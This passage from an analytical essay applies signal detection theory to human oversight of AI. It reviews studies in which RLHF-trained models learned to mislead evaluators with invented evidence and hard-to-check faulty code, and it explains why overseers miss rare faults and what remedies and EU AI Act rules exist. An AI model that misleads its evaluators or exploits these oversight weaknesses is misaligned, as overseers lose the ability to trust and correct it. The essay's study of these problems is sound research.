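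Half the participants had first read two arguments by the model, one for each answer. Their overall accuracy was not reliably different from that of the others (73% against 69%), but they did better than the others when the model was wrong (p < 0.001). By an ordinary test, a p-value that low requires hit rates about 23 points apart, such as 49% with the arguments and 26% without them. The false alarm rates would then have been about 19% and 17%, and d' about 0.85 and 0.3. I find this the most promising result in the paper, although it comes from an exploratory analysis. A planned test of how far participants' confidence moved towards right and wrong answers found no such gain in discrimination.

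In the second study, people had more time and better tools. The researchers hired 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For every question, they read an answer by GPT-4, again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions from GPT-4 that might help them check its answer. They scored 73%, and the other half scored 74%.

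Doing research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Jakob and colleagues point out that signal detection theory treats a shift in perceived evidence that affects all cases equally as response bias. By that reasoning, the part of this increase common to right and wrong answers was a stronger bias towards accepting GPT-4's answers. Participants did move further towards GPT-4's answer when it was right, so they had learned something about which answers to trust, but not enough to outperform GPT-4.

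Ten other people did the same research without seeing GPT-4's answers and averaged 73%. If their evidence was typical and independent of GPT-4's mistakes, someone who combined it sensibly with an answer known to be 75% reliable would have scored about 80%. The freelancers scored well below that. The comparison is rough, because the sample was only ten people and GPT-4 may have failed on questions that people also find hard.

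The spread of the scores also suggests that the freelancers who saw only GPT-4's answer deferred to it. Chance alone would give independent scores on 48 questions a standard deviation of about 0.06. The standard deviation among the ten unassisted people was 0.12, so they differed in skill. Among these freelancers it was 0.04, less than chance would produce, as one would expect if most of them accepted most of the same answers.

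### Training a model on human approval

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers train the first model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. If raters miss certain faults, the training may reward answers with those faults.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this worry in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. The evaluators didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

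What Wen and colleagues call a false positive, a wrong output that the evaluator approved, is a miss in the coding used here.

| Task and source of the training reward | Misses before RLHF | Misses after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward from judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, reward from general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

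The models had barely improved at either task. In the published totals for the programming task, evaluators' approval rate rose by 14.3 percentage points after RLHF, and their error rate rose by 14.4 points. Because the share of correct programs hardly changed, nearly all the extra approvals must have gone to wrong programs. Evaluators' d' fell because they approved more wrong programs while approving correct ones about as often as before. If a third of the programs were correct, d' fell from roughly 0.9 to somewhat below 0.5.

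Evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness doesn't explain the change. These programs were harder to read, and faulty ones often passed every test the evaluator thought of. In the story task, the trained models invented more convincing evidence and stopped contradicting themselves.

Later work casts doubt on how the models came to behave this way. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code and found that the training had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The model that supplied the reward was not given the story. Under those conditions, a model can only learn to give answers that sound right.

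Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the two story experiments with full texts and a newer model. Accuracy rose to 72% during training, compared with about 50% in the original, and the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. They did not repeat the human evaluations or the training on programs, where the original code had cut off about a third of the tasks. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

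The experiment by Wen and colleagues therefore remains good evidence that persuasive wrong answers lower evaluators' sensitivity, but weak evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such answers. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) is consistent with the original claim. It found that RLHF raised the share of top ratings to more than 80% and, in a shopping benchmark, increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unsupported claims and statements that were true but misleading. These results show that approval and misleading language can rise together, but they don't measure how often evaluators accept false answers.

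### Why overseers miss rare faults

At least a quarter of the outputs in the experiments above were wrong, but a good system may make faults in only 1% of its outputs or fewer. The next table shows what an ideal overseer with a d' of 2 does at different fault rates, if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad.

| Share of outputs that are faulty | Best c | Faulty outputs caught | Sound outputs flagged |
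|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00 | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | +1.10 | 46% | 1.8% |
| 1% | +2.30 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 0.1% | +3.45 | 0.7% | almost none |

Even without fatigue, this overseer misses 90% of the faults when they make up 1% of outputs. Real people shift their criterion in the same direction, but by less. An overseer can justify c = 0 at that fault rate only if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Out of 1,000 outputs, the overseer would then catch about eight of the ten faults and raise 157 false alarms. About 95% of the flags would be wrong, and the colleagues who have to deal with them will probably ask for fewer.

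Waning attention adds to the problem. According to Gaube and colleagues, people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring because they can't sustain vigilance. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone supervising a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind will wander. Overseers miss cues when they aren't paying attention, which lowers d'. The criterion may also shift, as it usually does among the quality-control inspectors mentioned earlier. Gaube and colleagues add that productivity targets can reward people for accepting outputs quickly.

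Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, can affect either sensitivity or the criterion. Some people stop checking because the system has given an answer, which lowers their sensitivity. Others check and find something odd but decide the system is probably right, which is a bias towards accepting. An organisation that counts only missed faults can't tell which problem an overseer has. It could find out by planting faulty outputs among sound ones and calculating sensitivity (d') and criterion (c) for each overseer. The planted faults have to be rare, because overseers who see a fault in every second output will become more suspicious than they are in their normal work.

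Better models make human oversight harder. They produce fewer faults, which raises the optimal criterion (the amount of evidence a reviewer should require before flagging a fault), and the remaining faults are likely to be subtle.

### What carries over from studies of authorship

The d' values from authorship experiments can't be used to estimate how well people will catch a model's errors, because the two tasks draw on different evidence. Doru's participants, for example, rarely cited errors of content when they judged authorship. A reader with a d' of 0.4 on news items may be excellent at spotting a false claim about medicine, and an expert at recognizing AI prose may overlook an invented statistic. An overseer can also look for evidence outside the text by running a program, opening a cited source or repeating a calculation.

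Misleading cues seem to matter in both tasks, because people took how well a text read as evidence of who wrote it or whether it was correct. The Czech participants tended to credit the more readable passage to a human, and the evaluators in the story task accepted wrong answers that were coherent and full of invented quotations.

Jakesch and colleagues used people's habits of judgment to select AI profiles that would pass as human. RLHF can do something similar when raters' habits shape the reward. This kind of selection works against any judge who makes predictable mistakes, whatever they are judging.

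Fleckenstein's trainee teachers were overconfident when they judged authorship, and overconfidence appears in oversight too. In the story task, evaluators marked more wrong answers as correct with complete certainty after the model was trained with RLHF, though Wen and colleagues warn that their payment scheme discouraged people from admitting doubt. An overseer's confidence is therefore a poor guide to which decisions need a second look, unless someone has checked it against cases where the right answer is known.

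Scores also varied widely between individuals. Two of Recchia's ten unassisted participants scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 freelancers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Average scores can obscure a few people who would make good overseers, as they did in the authorship studies.

The lean towards accepting is only superficially similar to the lean towards "human" in authorship studies. Recchia's participants had good reason to trust the model, because the researchers had told them it was usually right, whereas people judging authorship seldom know how common AI texts are.

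No participant in these studies both classified texts as AI or human and checked AI answers. A direct test would have the same people do both tasks and correlate their d' values. Until someone runs that test, poor authorship detection is a reason to test overseers, but it isn't evidence that they will fail.

### Remedies that change sensitivity or the criterion

Choosing better overseers raises d' if the choice reflects skill rather than luck. If ten people each had a true accuracy of 73%, the best would typically score about 83% on 48 questions. The two top scorers got 88% and 90%, which suggests real skill, but a second test should confirm it. Copying that skill is hard. Recchia and colleagues trained GPT-4o on records of how the two had done their research, and it did no better than when they just asked it the questions.

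In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) compared several other remedies on one task. People recruited online judged whether sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model, were factually accurate. The set had 1,918 sentences with trusted labels. An AI fact-checker with access to a search engine judged the same sentences and gave a confidence level for each.

| Who judged the sentences | Percent correct |
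|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority of five or six people | 80.6% |
| AI fact-checker | 87.7% |
| AI fact-checker, with people judging the 280 sentences it was least sure of | 89.3% |
| The same, with people also seeing the evidence the AI had found | 91.3% |

Majority voting among five people who were each right 75% of the time raised accuracy to only 80.6%. It would have reached about 90% if their errors had been independent, so many of them must have misjudged the same sentences. Voting nearly eliminated errors among the expert freelancers who judged authorship, because they looked for different clues. Voting would correct few errors among overseers who have all read and accepted the same AI's answer.

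Dividing the work by confidence succeeded because the AI's confidence roughly indicated when it was likely to be wrong. On the 280 difficult sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people 71.3%. Judging from the final figure in the table, people who also saw the AI's evidence reached about 85%.

Raters relied too much on AI assistance when it included the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence. Search results and quotations alone helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. This is what we would expect if evidence raises sensitivity while a verdict mostly pulls people towards the AI's answer, though separate hit and false alarm rates would test this better. As raters improved with practice, the evidence stopped helping, and displays that pushed them towards a verdict became harmful.

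A division of labour can also fail as models improve. In a 2022 experiment, people who consulted a model outperformed both the model and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, participants did worse when they talked to the model for longer. They suspect that participants gave their own answer when they knew it and accepted the model's when they didn't. This approach works only while people know things that the model doesn't.

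Offering people money to be more careful had little visible effect. Telling participants about a possible £6 bonus did not change the results of Recchia's first study. In the second study, some freelancers earned an extra $15 for every right answer and still became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after their research.

Readers can use an accurate label to identify whether a person or an AI wrote a text, but not to distinguish sound AI outputs from faulty ones, since both carry the same label. Labels can make readers more suspicious of everything an AI writes, which is a change of criterion. They can raise sensitivity to faults only if they prompt readers to check more carefully.

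### Articles 14 and 50 of the EU AI Act

European law relies on both oversight and labels. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. An amendment postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to August 2, 2028 for those built into products already covered by EU safety law (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026).

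Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, their possible tendency to rely too much on a system's output. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) object that awareness is a narrow remedy because design and working conditions also cause the bias. They add that the provider must enable this awareness, while the organisation using the system chooses the overseers and organises their work. In signal detection terms, a reminder about automation bias may make people less willing to accept outputs, but it gives them no new evidence about which ones are wrong.

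The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) likewise warns that simply adding a human to a decision does not ensure a better outcome. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways of checking whether oversight works. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm, for instance, that the overseer has had training and that there is a stop button. Alternatively, researchers can measure whether overseers catch faulty outputs, which is more informative but much more expensive.

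Testing an overseer takes much longer when faults are rare. Fifty faulty outputs would give a hit rate with a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points. At a fault rate of 1%, the overseer would have to judge about 5,000 outputs to see that many faults, which would take more than 80 hours at one minute each. A regulator could spread the test over many overseers, but would then learn about the group and very little about any one of them.

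Article 50 of the EU AI Act concerns disclosure and has applied since August 2, 2026. Providers must tell people when they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. They must also mark generated content in a form that software can detect, though generative systems already on the market get a few extra months to meet this duty. Organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose its origin.

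They don't have to do so if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Readers may then have to judge the text's origin on their own, and its accuracy depends on a reviewer whose hit rate nobody has measured.
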